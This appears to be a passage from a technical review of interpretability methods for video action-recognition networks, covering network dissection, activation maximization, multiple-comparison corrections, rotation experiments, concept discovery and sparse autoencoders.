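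A later study comes close to being a control. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) dissected a ResNet-50 trained on Moments in Time, which they state works on images. They used Broden plus a smaller version of the action label set, with 210 actions and about 23,000 images, and the same cut-off of 0.04. In the last convolutional layer, 1,134 of the 2,048 units got a label, and 348 of these had an action label, covering 93 different actions.

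A network that processes one image at a time cannot represent movement between frames, yet a sixth of its units matched actions. Units can therefore match dozens of actions without the network using motion. This network's counts were lower than those for the network that Monfort and colleagues dissected, but the difference cannot be attributed to the lack of temporal information. The two networks were trained and scored with different labels, and the one Monfort and colleagues dissected may also have been 2D. A fair comparison would use 2D and 3D networks trained on the same clips and scored with the same annotations. Even then, extra action labels in the 3D network might reflect better recognition of appearance.

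Part of the difficulty is that "action" in this label set covers a body in a certain pose, the objects it uses and the place where the action happens, as long as a worker considers them important for recognizing the action. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) instead describes a video classifier with separate sets of concepts for motion dynamics, objects and scenes. "Baseball bat" and "tennis court" belong to the object and scene sets, so they can't be counted as motion merely because they often accompany it.

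### Synthesizing the input that most activates a unit

Earlier work did include movement but produced no alignment scores. In *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018) studied a two-stream network trained on UCF101, a dataset with 101 classes of human action. This version merges the two streams at the last convolutional layer instead of only averaging their predictions, so a unit there can depend on both the ordinary image and the optical flow.

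Their method, activation maximization, needs no labelled images. It starts with random noise in both inputs and calculates how a small change to each input value would change the unit's activation. It then changes the values in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this until the input settles. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout. Without further restrictions, the result may look nothing like a natural video, so Feichtenhofer and colleagues added penalties. Written for an input *v*, the quantity to maximize is

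$$\frac{a(v)}{s}-\lambda_1 R(v)-\lambda_2\sum\Big[\kappa\big((\nabla_x v)^2+(\nabla_y v)^2\big)+\chi(\nabla_t v)^2\Big]$$

where $a(v)$ is the unit's activation summed over all positions and $s$ is a scaling constant. $R(v)$ penalizes extreme values, and the sum penalizes abrupt changes. The constant κ controls the penalty for changes across space and χ the penalty for changes over time. A large χ gives flow that varies slowly, while χ = 0 leaves its variation over time unrestricted.

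For one unit, the synthesized image contained coloured blobs and the synthesized flow contained circular regions moving in straight lines. Feichtenhofer and colleagues suggest that the unit could help recognize billiards. Without a penalty on temporal change, the flow instead accelerated outwards in several directions, a bit like balls scattering after a shot. The image also gained a dark spot with skin-coloured surroundings, possibly a head, although the penalties on the image were the same as before. The researchers take this as evidence that the unit responds to a particular appearance together with a particular movement.

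Another unit seemed to fit "playing tabla", a class of drumming videos. Under strong penalties, the image showed a skin-coloured blob and the flow showed horizontal movement in the same area, possibly the drummer's head. Under weak temporal penalties, the image showed a drum with shapes like hands and arms near it, and the flow oscillated rapidly where the hands would strike.

Some units were less specific, producing patterns that could fit several classes, such as yo-yo and nunchucks, or various ball sports. One unit in an earlier layer of the flow stream produced blobs moving upwards. With a lower penalty on temporal change, the blobs moved more, but still upwards. The patterns for other early units also kept their direction as the speed changed. Feichtenhofer and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to respond to a direction of movement across a range of speeds. The journal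 version, *Deep Insights into Convolutional Networks for Video Recognition* (2019), repeats this conclusion.

These results provide evidence about motion that dissection on stills cannot. If a unit at the fusion layer ignored the flow, changing the flow would not change its activation, so the procedure would not be expected to produce moving circles. A structured flow pattern is therefore evidence that the flow affects the unit. Direction of movement is also a motion concept in the strict sense, unlike anything workers could mark in a single frame.

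The pictures do not show how much the flow matters. Take two invented units, each with an appearance term *p* and a motion term *q* that range from 0 to 1:

$$a_1=10p+q,\qquad a_2=p+10q$$

Both units are most active when *p* and *q* are 1, so both have an ideal input with the right appearance and the right movement. But on a frozen clip with the right appearance, the first unit keeps 10/11 of its maximum activation and the second only 1/11. Penalties may weaken the less important part of the picture, but the published images wouldn't necessarily show this. Feichtenhofer and colleagues scaled the values in each sequence to use the full display range, which can make a faint movement look as strong as a large one.

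The content of the picture also depends on the penalties, as the billiards unit shows, and no single setting is correct. Feichtenhofer and colleagues reasonably treat this variation as information about the range of inputs that activate the unit, but it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. They deliberately avoided labelled examples so that the pictures would not be biased towards a particular set of samples. The names "billiards" and "playing tabla" come instead from people who compared the pictures with videos of a class. The paper is suitably cautious in its wording, describing units that "could relate" to a class or "seem" to capture something.

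A synthesized input also does not show what else activates the unit. A unit whose best input moves upwards might respond almost as strongly to sideways movement. Establishing that it detects a direction at any speed would require measuring its activation on the same movement at several speeds and in several directions. The synthesized input may also be very different from anything in a real video, and the pictures do not give the unit's precision or recall on clips that people have labelled.

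The visualizations were perhaps most useful for finding odd cues the network used. "Apply lipstick" and "apply eye makeup" look very similar, but the network classified more than 90% of the test clips in each class correctly. The visualizations of the two output units suggested one reason. The lipstick unit responded to moving eyes, while the eye makeup visualizations showed still eyes, presumably because people keep their eyes still while someone puts makeup on them.

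This is a motion cue, but it isn't the motion of applying lipstick. It resembles the association of "crawling" with babies, except that here the accompanying feature is a movement. So a unit that responds to motion may not respond to the motion its label names. Feichtenhofer and colleagues present the explanation as a presumption. Testing it would require lipstick clips in which the eyes stay still and eye-makeup clips in which they move.

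## When a match is chance or an artefact

Monfort and colleagues found a label for nearly every unit they examined. The units may match actions well, or a search through hundreds of actions may turn up a label for almost any unit. To tell which, researchers need to know what scores would arise without any real match, and whether each label still fits on videos that were not used to choose it.

### The best of a million scores

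A layer of 2,048 units and a list of 549 action classes give 1,124,352 pairs. Suppose someone tests every pair and accepts those with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if the unit and the concept are unrelated.) Even if no unit were related to any action, about 56,000 pairs would pass, or about 27 per unit, so practically every unit would get a label.

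*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience study of this problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper gives a similar demonstration using BERT, a language network, with random weights instead of trained ones. Activations along a number of directions, recorded for 300 sentences from film reviews, correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05).

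The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of comparisons. Here the limit becomes 0.05 / 1,124,352, or about 0.000000044. This keeps the probability of any false match among all the pairs at 5% or less.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, ran a search much like the one for action units. They looked for neurons that respond to a single diagnostic code in a network that makes predictions from tables, in this case hospital records. For each of four prediction tasks, they picked the neuron and code with the best combination of strength and exclusiveness. After a Bonferroni correction, only two of the four pairs were significant. In one of the other two, the neuron had the strongest association with transport accidents of all 2,304 neurons, but its corrected p-value was 1.00. Some neuron has to rank first for every concept,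 so ranking first is not evidence of a match. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that their test assumes independent scores, which is doubtful for neurons in connected layers and for codes arranged in a hierarchy.

A more lenient approach limits the false discovery rate, which *False discovery rate regression* (2013) describes as the proportion of false positives among the accepted results. The usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the *m* p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

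$$p_{(k)}\le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}$$

It then accepts the first *k* results. If 10,000 of the 1.12 million pairs pass, the limit is 0.00044, ten thousand times the Bonferroni limit. On average up to 500 of the accepted pairs will be false, and we can't tell which ones. That may be good enough for estimating how many units in a layer match actions, but not for a claim about unit 2025. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) applies this kind of control to directions in a network. It compares the task to screening thousands of genes for a link to a disease, with almost all of them expected to be irrelevant.

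Both procedures need a p-value for each pair, and no formula gives a reliable one for IoU. A permutation test estimates it instead by keeping the unit's activation maps fixed, reassigning the annotations to the images at random, and recomputing the score. After *B* shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which occurs when the real score is higher than every shuffled one. Getting below the Bonferroni limit therefore takes at least 22.5 million shuffles, and more for a stable estimate.

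The permutation test on the maximum score needs far fewer. *PERMUTOOLS* (2024), which describes a software package for such tests, credits the method to work by Blair and Karniski and by Westfall and Young in 1993. For dissection it would work like this:

1. Shuffle the annotations between images. Each image's annotation moves as a whole, with all its concepts.
2. Compute the scores of all 1.12 million pairs and record only the highest.
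3. Repeat this 1,000 times and find the value that the highest score exceeds in 5% of the shuffles.
4. Accept the real pairs that score above this value.

If no unit is related to any concept, the real data are like one more shuffle, so the probability that at least one pair passes is about 5%. This already accounts for the number of pairs, because every shuffle searches all of them. A thousand shuffles are enough because the cut-off is the 95th percentile, which leaves about 50 shuffles above it. Estimating the Bonferroni limit by shuffling would take far more, because chance would reach that limit only about once in 22 million tries.

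The method is also less strict than Bonferroni when units resemble each other. Bonferroni counts two nearly identical units as separate comparisons, but their scores rise and fall together in the shuffles, so the second unit hardly raises the maximum. Researchers who can tolerate a few false positives can relax the method further. For example, *Corrections for multiple comparisons in voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping* (2016), on linking brain damage to symptoms, uses the tenth-highest score of each shuffle instead of the highest, to limit the risk of ten or more false positives.

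Chance IoU is higher for concepts that cover more pixels. A unit active on 0.5% of pixels has an average IoU of about 0.0006 with shuffled surfing boxes, but about 0.005 with a concept that covers 9% of pixels. The maximum shuffled score would therefore tend to come from common concepts, and a good surfing unit might fail to exceed it. One solution is to express each score as the number of standard deviations above the shuffled average for that unit and concept, and to take the maximum of those values.

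The action labels probably did not pass by chance in this sense. Monfort and colleagues used the IoU cut-off of 0.04 without a significance test, but an unrelated unit would be very unlikely to reach it. In the surfing example, 123 of the 67,468 frames show surfing, and a box covers 40% of each. To pass, a unit must cover 37 of these boxes completely, or more of them partly. An unrelated unit has its best chance if it covers exactly the area of the box whenever it is active. It would then be active in 1.25% of all frames, which means one or two surfing frames on average. The probability that it is active in 37 or more surfing frames is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so even a million attempts would almost certainly produce no match. Chance is a bigger concern in studies with a few hundred clips, or with scores for which any value above the shuffled average counts as a match.

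However, showing that a unit and a concept are related is a modest result. A filter with random weights may respond to bright patches, and its activation would then be related to surfing because foam is bright. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls uncorrected correlations the easy case. In the harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized network. The paper recommends repeating the analysis on the same architecture with random weights. For action units, this would mean dissecting an untrained ResNet-50 with the same frames and boxes, and measuring how much higher the trained units score.

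### What a longer list of labels proves

If each unit's activity threshold stays fixed, adding concepts can raise a unit's best score but never lower it, so the number of labelled units tends to rise whatever the new concepts are. In practice, the images that come with new concepts may shift the threshold a little.

In the 2019 study, 697 units had no Broden label. Suppose each of the 549 action classes had a one in a thousand chance of passing the cut-off with a given unit, only because its frames share a colour or layout with whatever activates the unit. Then 42% of those units, or about 295, would gain a label. In fact 672 did, but the one in a thousand rate is a guess, and a rate of six in a thousand would be enough to label nearly all of them. The increase alone is therefore not evidence that the units represent actions.

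The length of the list cannot be the whole explanation either, because the action list has fewer than half as many concepts as Broden, yet on its own it labelled more units. The action regions were easier to match, perhaps because the units really are closer to actions than to objects and textures, because the boxes are large, or because each class has its own typical scenery in the frames.

A fairer comparison would use a control list of the same length. Workers would mark 549 things that aren't actions, such as clothing, equipment and backgrounds, in the same frames, with a similar number of frames per label and similar box sizes. If Broden plus the control list labels as many units as Broden plus actions, the increase has little to do with actions. One could also dissect a network trained to recognise objects. If adding the action list raises its number of labelled units just as much,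 training on actions isn't the reason for the rise.

### Rare actions and misleading scores

Most actions are absent from most clips, and some scores hardly react to the few clips that matter. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label for this. They took units together with labels that suited them and damaged the labels in two ways:

- In the *missing labels test*, they removed the concept from a random half of the inputs that had it. This imitates a label that is too narrow.
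- In the *extra labels test*, they added it to random other inputs until twice as many had it, which imitates a label that is too broad.

A usable score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in all versions of the tests. The units included real ones from vision and language networks and simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives results for the real units. Some scores come in two forms, depending on whether the unit's activation is used to predict the label or the label is used to predict the activation.

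| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| AUC, unit predicts label | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| AUC, label predicts unit | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC, label predicts unit | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Accuracy (the share of inputs where unit and label agree) and Spearman correlation (which compares the inputs' rankings by unit and by label) failed both tests. Both metrics depend mainly on the many inputs where the concept is absent and the unit inactive. Each version of AUC failed one test. F1, IoU, AUPRC and Pearson correlation passed. The version of AUPRC in which the unit predicts the label also passed on real units. It fell short only for simulated concepts present in half of all inputs, which is far more often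 than any action occurs in these datasets.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Take 100,000 clips, of which 100 show surfing, and a unit that is active on exactly those 100. With the unit as the predictor, the scores are:

| Score | Correct labels | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AUPRC | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

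The third column also describes a unit labelled "surfing" that responds equally to surfing and kayaking. Only half of its active clips show surfing, but its AUC is still 0.9998 because the 50 kayaking clips are such a small share of the 99,950 clips without surfing. If half of all clips showed surfing, the same confusion would lower AUC to about 0.83.

This matters for *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, which chooses labels by AUC with the unit as the predictor. *CoSy* notes that the method also reports statistical significance, but that doesn't solve the problem. The kayaking and surfing unit is clearly related to surfing, yet the label "surfing" covers only part of what it responds to.

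Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose correct name is known, mostly in the output layer. They scored every unit with every name and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest, where 1 is perfect. Pearson correlation did best at 0.88. Among the other scores above, AUPRC reached 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81, accuracy 0.72 and Spearman correlation only 0.09. They caution that hidden units may differ from output units, and that a score must pass the two tests to be reliable, but passing doesn't guarantee reliability. For instance, IoU passes despite its low ceiling for rare concepts.

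### Frames from the same video

Significance depends on the number of independent observations, and the frames of a clip are not independent. If the sea is in one frame, it is almost certainly in the next. With *n* frames in total, *m* frames per clip and a correlation ρ between a unit's activations in two frames of the same clip, the effective number of observations for a clip-level label is roughly

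$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

A test might use 40 three-second clips at 25 frames per second, or 3,000 frames in total, with half the clips labelled "surfing". If a unit's activation has a weak correlation of 0.12 with the label, treating the frames as independent gives a p-value of about 0.00000000005, which is below even the Bonferroni threshold for 1.12 million comparisons. But if the correlation between frames of the same clip (ρ) is 0.9, the 3,000 frames carry about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the p-value is about 0.42. The unit may have responded to the weather in a few of the surfing clips.

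Shuffling single frames in a permutation test repeats the same mistake. The shuffled correlations then have a standard deviation of 0.018, so a correlation of 0.12 looks far too large to be chance. Shuffling whole videos, so that all frames of a video keep a common label, gives a standard deviation of about 0.15, which puts 0.12 well within the range expected by chance.

The unit of shuffling should be the source video rather than the clip, because clips cut from the same video share people, places and cameras. In SSv2 the unit should probably be the worker, because one worker's videos may well show the same object, table and hands.

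Shuffling by source also shows when there is little data. If 3 of 20 videos show surfing, the labels can be assigned in only 1,140 ways, so the p-value can't be below about 0.0009, however many frames the videos have.

The frames that Monfort and colleagues annotated each come from a different video, so their action set does not have this problem. The pixels within a frame, however, are not independent. Enlarging a unit's 7 × 7 map to 224 × 224 pixels produces 50,176 values that depend on only 49 numbers. A test that treats pixels as independent would find almost everything significant, so each image's annotation has to be shuffled as a whole.

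### Labels that travel together, missing labels and boxes

Shuffling cannot show which of two things a unit responds to if they occur in the same videos. Suppose 100 clips show crawling, 90 of them by babies, and another 60 clips show babies doing something else. A unit that is active on every clip with a baby and on no others has an IoU with "crawling" of 90 / (150 + 100 − 90) = 0.56. This score would be outstanding, and a permutation test would confirm that it isn't due to chance.

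The remedy is to divide the clips into those with and without a baby, and shuffle the "crawling" labels only within each group. The baby unit is active on all clips in the first group and none in the second, so its IoU is the same after every shuffle, and its match with "crawling" is no longer evidence that it detects crawling. A unit that does detect crawling would score higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. The test only works if someone has also labelled the babies, and if enough clips show babies who aren't crawling.

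Missing labels can also inflate a unit's measured recall when they aren't missing at random. To find additional actions for Multi-Moments in Time, Monfort and colleagues had workers check candidate labels, some drawn from words related to the existing labels and others from the top prediction of a network trained on the original dataset. They acknowledge that this brings some of the model's bias into the selection, but consider it acceptable in combination with the other methods. As a result, labels are more likely to be missing from clips where that network failed to recognise the action. A unit in a similar network is probably inactive on those clips too, but without the label they aren't counted as misses.

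Checking every clip for every action would cost too much, but a sample is often enough. Suppose a unit is active on 500 of 100,000 clips. Workers check all 500 for laughing, plus 2,000 of the other 99,500, each of which represents about 50 clips. If they find laughing in 400 of the 500 and 4 of the 2,000, the unit's precision is 80%, and it missed about 200 laughing clips, so its recall is about 67%. The weighting matters because even Pearson correlation failed the extra labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues mixed highly activating and random inputs in equal parts without correcting for it.

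Box size and position can also produce overlap without a match. If a unit responds to the beach and its activity is spread evenly over each surfing frame, a box that covers 40% of the frame will contain 40% of that activity, and a larger box will contain more. People also tend to keep the action in the middle of the picture, so a unit that is active only near the centre for some unrelated reason could have all its activity inside the box, far more than the 40% expected from area alone.

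One can check for this by swapping boxes among frames of the same action, so that each surfing frame gets the box from another surfing frame. If the overlap stays the same, the unit helps identify surfing frames but shows no sign of tracking the surfer. If the overlap drops clearly, the unit's activity is tied to the marked region in each particular frame. The earlier test, which swaps annotations between all frames, can't distinguish these cases because a beach unit would pass it.

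### New videos and a second dataset

The highest label score is probably due in part to chance. Suppose 20 labels fit a unit equally well, each with a true score of 0.05, and the choice of videos adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 will score about 0.069 on average. On new videos, the same label will score 0.05 on average.

For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data for choosing a label and for evaluating it. For action units, this would mean splitting the source videos into two halves, setting each unit's threshold and choosing its label on the first half, and computing the score on the second. This also reduces the multiple comparisons problem, because testing each unit with only one label cuts the number of comparisons from 1.12 million to 2,048. The Bonferroni limit rises to 0.000024, and about 41,000 shuffles are enough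 to obtain a p-value that low.

New videos from the same collection have the same biases as the old ones, so a second dataset is a harder test. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label the units of a place-recognition image network twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two of the image collections that make up Broden. Of the 123 units that received a label from both, 69 had very different labels in the paper's full list (the main text gives 60). For example, unit 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and "horse" with Pascal (IoU 0.171).

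A unit that responds to both pool tables and horses could produce this result without any error in the labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected this as the general explanation because only 7 of the 69 units passed an IoU of 0.04 for both of their labels. That check is weaker than it seems, because some low scores may come from differences between the datasets. Nine of the units changed to "bus" in Pascal but have an IoU of 0.0 for "bus" in ADE20k. ADE20k labels buses "autobus", so the zeros probably reflect the vocabulary rather than the units. Concepts can also be much rarer in one dataset, which limits the IoU a unit can reach for them. Dogs are in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Some of the label changes are also mild, such as "car" to "bus" and "sea" to "boat".

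Even with these allowances, many of the labels evidently depended on which images were used. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that bedrooms in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k shows the whole room. They recommend a dataset that resembles the network's training data. This is sensible for describing what the network does in normal use, but it would not expose a "crawling" unit that responds to babies, because the training data have the same bias.

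Language models have the same problem. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons in BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning on one set of texts and a completely different one on another. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this both to the choice of dataset and to the practice of looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most.

The action frames of Monfort and colleagues come from three datasets, which makes a replication fairly easy to set up. One could choose the labels on frames from Moments in Time and score them on frames from Kinetics. One would first have to match the class names, so that a running unit doesn't fail merely because one list has "running" and the other has "jogging". The score should also allow for differences in class frequency, for instance by comparison with shuffled labels in each dataset. An IoU cut-off of 0.04 would be a poor choice, because a class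 common enough to pass in one dataset may be too rare to pass in the other.

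## Whether single units are the right thing to label

Network Dissection scores each unit separately, which assumes that concepts line up with individual units. A layer could hold the same information without this alignment. A layer with 2,048 units describes each place in the video by 2,048 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but keeps all the distances between points, and the next layer could undo the rotation. So labeling single units makes sense only if the axes that training produced are special in some way.

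### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which has 256 units. Earlier work had found single units no easier to interpret than random combinations of units, so they took that as their default assumption. They drew a random rotation *Q* and replaced the layer's activations $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$, which makes each new unit a weighted mixture of all 256 old ones. When they compared the new units with the concepts in the Broden dataset, the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit had fallen by 80%. Partial rotations reduced the number by less.

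The rotation removes no information. If $g$ is the rest of the network, then $g'(r)=g(Q^{T}r)$ gives exactly the same output from the rotated layer, because $Q^{T}$ reverses $Q$. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations by freezing the lower layers and retraining the upper ones. Accuracy reached 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. When they repeated the dissection on two other versions of AlexNet, with ten rotations each, the rotations again reduced the number of matched concepts.

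Single units therefore match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. This is probably because the network sets each unit's negative values to zero, so a unit can stay at zero until its pattern appears. A mixture of 256 units doesn't have this property.

But matching more concepts than random axes doesn't show that units are the best directions to label. About a fifth as many concepts still matched after the rotation, so some labels would turn up even with arbitrary axes. Units also don't need to align with concepts for a network to perform well. Training with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations, considerably reduced the number of matched concepts, but accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 50.0% without it.

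AlexNet is an image network and Broden contains no actions, so the result may not hold for action units. To test this, one could rotate the 2,048 units that Monfort and colleagues dissected and score them again with the action regions. Before the rotation, 97% of the units got an action label. If almost as many did afterward, we would learn little about the units themselves from their labels.

There is less reason to expect special axes in a transformer, because a token's coordinates pass from layer to layer without a separate cut-off for each. Attention determines how much information one token takes from another by computing $q\cdot k$, where the query *q* is a list of numbers from the first token and the key *k* is a list from the second. Applying the same rotation $Q$ to both lists leaves this product unchanged, since $(Qq)\cdot(Qk)=q\cdot k$, so the axes of the queries and keys are arbitrary.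 Labelling coordinate 12 of the keys would therefore make little sense unless something else in training had singled it out.

### Mixed units and concepts spread over several units

Suppose a layer has just two units, A and B, and two concepts, "hand" and "cup". A hand raises both units by 1. A cup raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1. (Coordinates of a transformer token can be negative.)

| Present | A | B | (A + B)/2 | (A − B)/2 |
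|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cup | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A is mixed because it responds equally to hands and cups. Each concept is distributed because it affects both units. If the four cases are equally common and a value above 0.5 counts as active, A has an IoU of 2/3 with both concepts. B has an IoU of 1/2 with "hand", because it misses hands that hold cups, and 0 with "cup". The two combinations in the last columns have an IoU of 1 with "hand" and "cup" respectively. So the layer represents both concepts perfectly, even though neither unit matches either concept perfectly. Apart from scale, these combinations are the original axes turned by 45 degrees, with one of them flipped.

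No rotation can give every concept its own axis if there are more concepts than units. Three concepts can still share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one concept is present, the value along its own direction is 1 and the value along each of the other two is −½. When two are present, the value along each of their directions is ½ and the value along the third is −1, so a cut-off of ¼ still gives the right answer. When all three are present, they cancel to zero, which looks the same as when none is present. This arrangement therefore works as long as all three rarely occur together. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store many rare concepts in this way.

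In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) studied combinations of filters in image networks by learning a weight for every filter so that the weighted sum matched a given concept. Most concepts needed several filters, and many filters helped encode more than one concept. According to *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), Fong and Vedaldi recommended a version with only 16 non-zero weights as the best for explaining object concepts.

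This is compatible with the rotation experiment, because Bau and colleagues compared units with random combinations of units, while Fong and Vedaldi fitted combinations to a concept. Single units can match concepts better than random combinations do and still match them less well than fitted ones. Zhou and colleagues expected that a concept would often align with several units together, and they measured single units to find out how far the network had separated its concepts.

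The action units show signs of both patterns. The two units labelled "burning", one for smoke and one for flame, cover different parts of the concept, and a combination might cover more of it than either does. But a combination with 2,048 fitted weights can also fit incidental features of the training videos, such as a beach that appears in every surfing clip, so one has to score it on videos not used for fitting. Fitting a combination also requires a labelled concept, whereas the two methods below search for concepts in video networks without labels.

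### Space-time concepts without labels

Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, introduced Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD). They look for groups of similar activations in the network and only afterwards look at what the groups contain. Attention layers consist of several heads, which run side by side with their own queries and keys, and Kowal and colleagues analysed the keys of every head in every layer. For each head, the procedure is:

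1. Run 30 randomly chosen videos through the network and record the keys.
2. Divide each video into about 12 connected regions of space and time, called tubelets, so that the keys within a tubelet are similar. A setting called compactness determines how much the grouping favours positions that are close together over keys that are alike.
3. Average the keys within each tubelet, which gives one list of numbers per tubelet.
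4. Group the tubelets from all the videos. Each group is a concept.

For the last step, Kowal and colleagues put the tubelets in a table *T*, with one row per tubelet, and approximate it as

$$T\approx (TG)\,C$$

where *G* and *C* contain no negative numbers. Each row of *C* is the centre of one concept, and *TG* gives the strength with which each tubelet belongs to each concept. A more common factorization, which earlier studies had used for images, doesn't work here because keys can be negative.

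To rank the concepts, one could remove them one at a time and see how much performance drops. This barely works in transformers, where other heads make up for the loss. Kowal and colleagues therefore remove a large random selection of concepts from all layers at once and repeat this thousands of times. The importance of concept *i* is

$$s_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k\,:\,i\text{ removed}}\big(D-D_k\big)$$

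where *K* is the number of runs, *D* is the performance with nothing removed and $D_k$ is the performance in run *k*. A concept ranks highly if performance tends to be poor in the runs without it.

They applied this to four transformers. TCOW tracks an object while other things hide it. Two are versions of VideoMAE, which first learns from unlabelled video. One version had only this training, on SSv2, and the other was also trained to classify SSv2 actions. The fourth, InternVideo, learned to match videos and images with text.

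In all four networks, early layers mostly divided the video into regions by position. Concepts in the middle layers followed individual objects, and every network except TCOW, which learned from synthetic scenes, had concepts for hands. Some concepts in later layers resembled events. For the class "dropping something into something", the most important concept in the VideoMAE classifier covered the object until the drop, and then both the object and its container. The second most important covered the container but not the object, forming a ring. Three of the four networks had a concept that picked out containers before anything fell into them.

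Kowal and colleagues also searched for concepts that the networks share, using two SSv2 classes, "rolling something across a flat surface" and "dropping something behind something". They compared four concepts at a time, one from each network, by calculating the IoU of all four masks. They found 40 matching sets with an average IoU of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% over all possible sets.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Kowal and colleagues kept only sets that scored above 15%, so the average had to be above 15% whatever the concepts were. With so many possible sets, the highest scores will also be well above the average partly by chance. Repeating the search with the videos shuffled between networks would show how many of the 40 matches to expect by chance. Some of the agreement is still probably real, because an object that stands out from its background gives all four networks similar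 regions to find.

Better evidence comes from comparing concepts with regions that people or a simulator have marked. In TCOW, the best concept for containers had an IoU of 73.8% with the true containers, close to the 78.2% for TCOW's own trained output. For the target object, the best concept reached only 19.2%, against 36.8% for the output. Kowal and colleagues chose these concepts for their overlap, so the figures are probably somewhat too high. In a test on DAVIS'16, a collection of videos with outlined objects, they used one set of videos to find heads with good object concepts and another to score them. Given an object's outline in the first frame, concepts from VideoMAE and InternVideo tracked the object with an IoU between 43% and 46%. These networks had not been trained to outline objects, so this is good evidence that they contain directions for particular objects.

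Following a moving object doesn't require a temporal feature. A static feature for cups is active on the cup in every frame, and joining those regions over time produces a tube that moves with the cup. The concept for containers is harder to interpret. The network may use a later frame to recognize that something will fall into the bowl, or an open bowl may simply look like a container.

VTCD is also likely to miss some kinds of motion. Kowal and colleagues note that it has difficulty with concepts that aren't confined to one region. A leftward camera pan moves everything in the frame, and "moving left" can apply to several separate objects at once. The network could have a direction in activation space for either concept without producing a compact tubelet.

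### A sparse dictionary for video

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions instead of regions. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the activations of two transformers. For a token *x*, the SAE computes

$$z=\operatorname{TopK}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(W_e(x-b)+b_e),\,64\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d\,z+b$$

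The encoder $W_e$ turns the 768 coordinates of the token into 6,144 features. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK sets all but the 64 highest values to zero. The decoder $W_d$ assigns a direction to each feature and adds up the directions of the active ones, weighted by their activations. The constants $b$ and $b_e$ are also learned. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible, in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing.

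Dokme and Vishwanath used two transformers, DINOv2 and VideoMAE. DINOv2 is an image network, which they applied to 16 frames of each clip. Most of their results come from DINOv2 and 10,000 SSv2 clips. Because DINOv2 processes the frames one by one and the SAE encodes each token separately, every DINOv2 feature is static.

The SAE features also flickered. Dokme and Vishwanath measured this by lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a feature's activation in one frame and in the next. It was 0.435 for DINOv2's raw activations and 0.277 for the SAE features. They attribute the drop to TopK. For example, if TopK allows only one active feature, a small change in two features' values, from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, makes the first feature drop from 0.51 to 0 and the second rise from 0 to 0.51.

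To reduce the flicker, Dokme and Vishwanath added a training term that rewards similar features at the same position in consecutive frames. This raised the autocorrelation to 0.299. A second change, which makes a fifth of the dictionary reconstruct the token on its own, raised it further, to as much as 0.462, but the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs (R²) fell from 0.454 to 0.281. Averaging the features over frames after training left the autocorrelation at 0.280 or lower and reduced the accuracy with which the features predict the action from 19.1% to 8% or less.

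Steadier features are easier to follow through a clip, but they aren't closer to motion concepts. In DINOv2 they are still static, because the trained SAE still encodes each token separately. A hand feature should also switch off in one place and on in another as the hand moves across the frame, and a feature for a brief impact should be active only briefly. The features with the highest autocorrelation may well be those for stationary objects such as the table.

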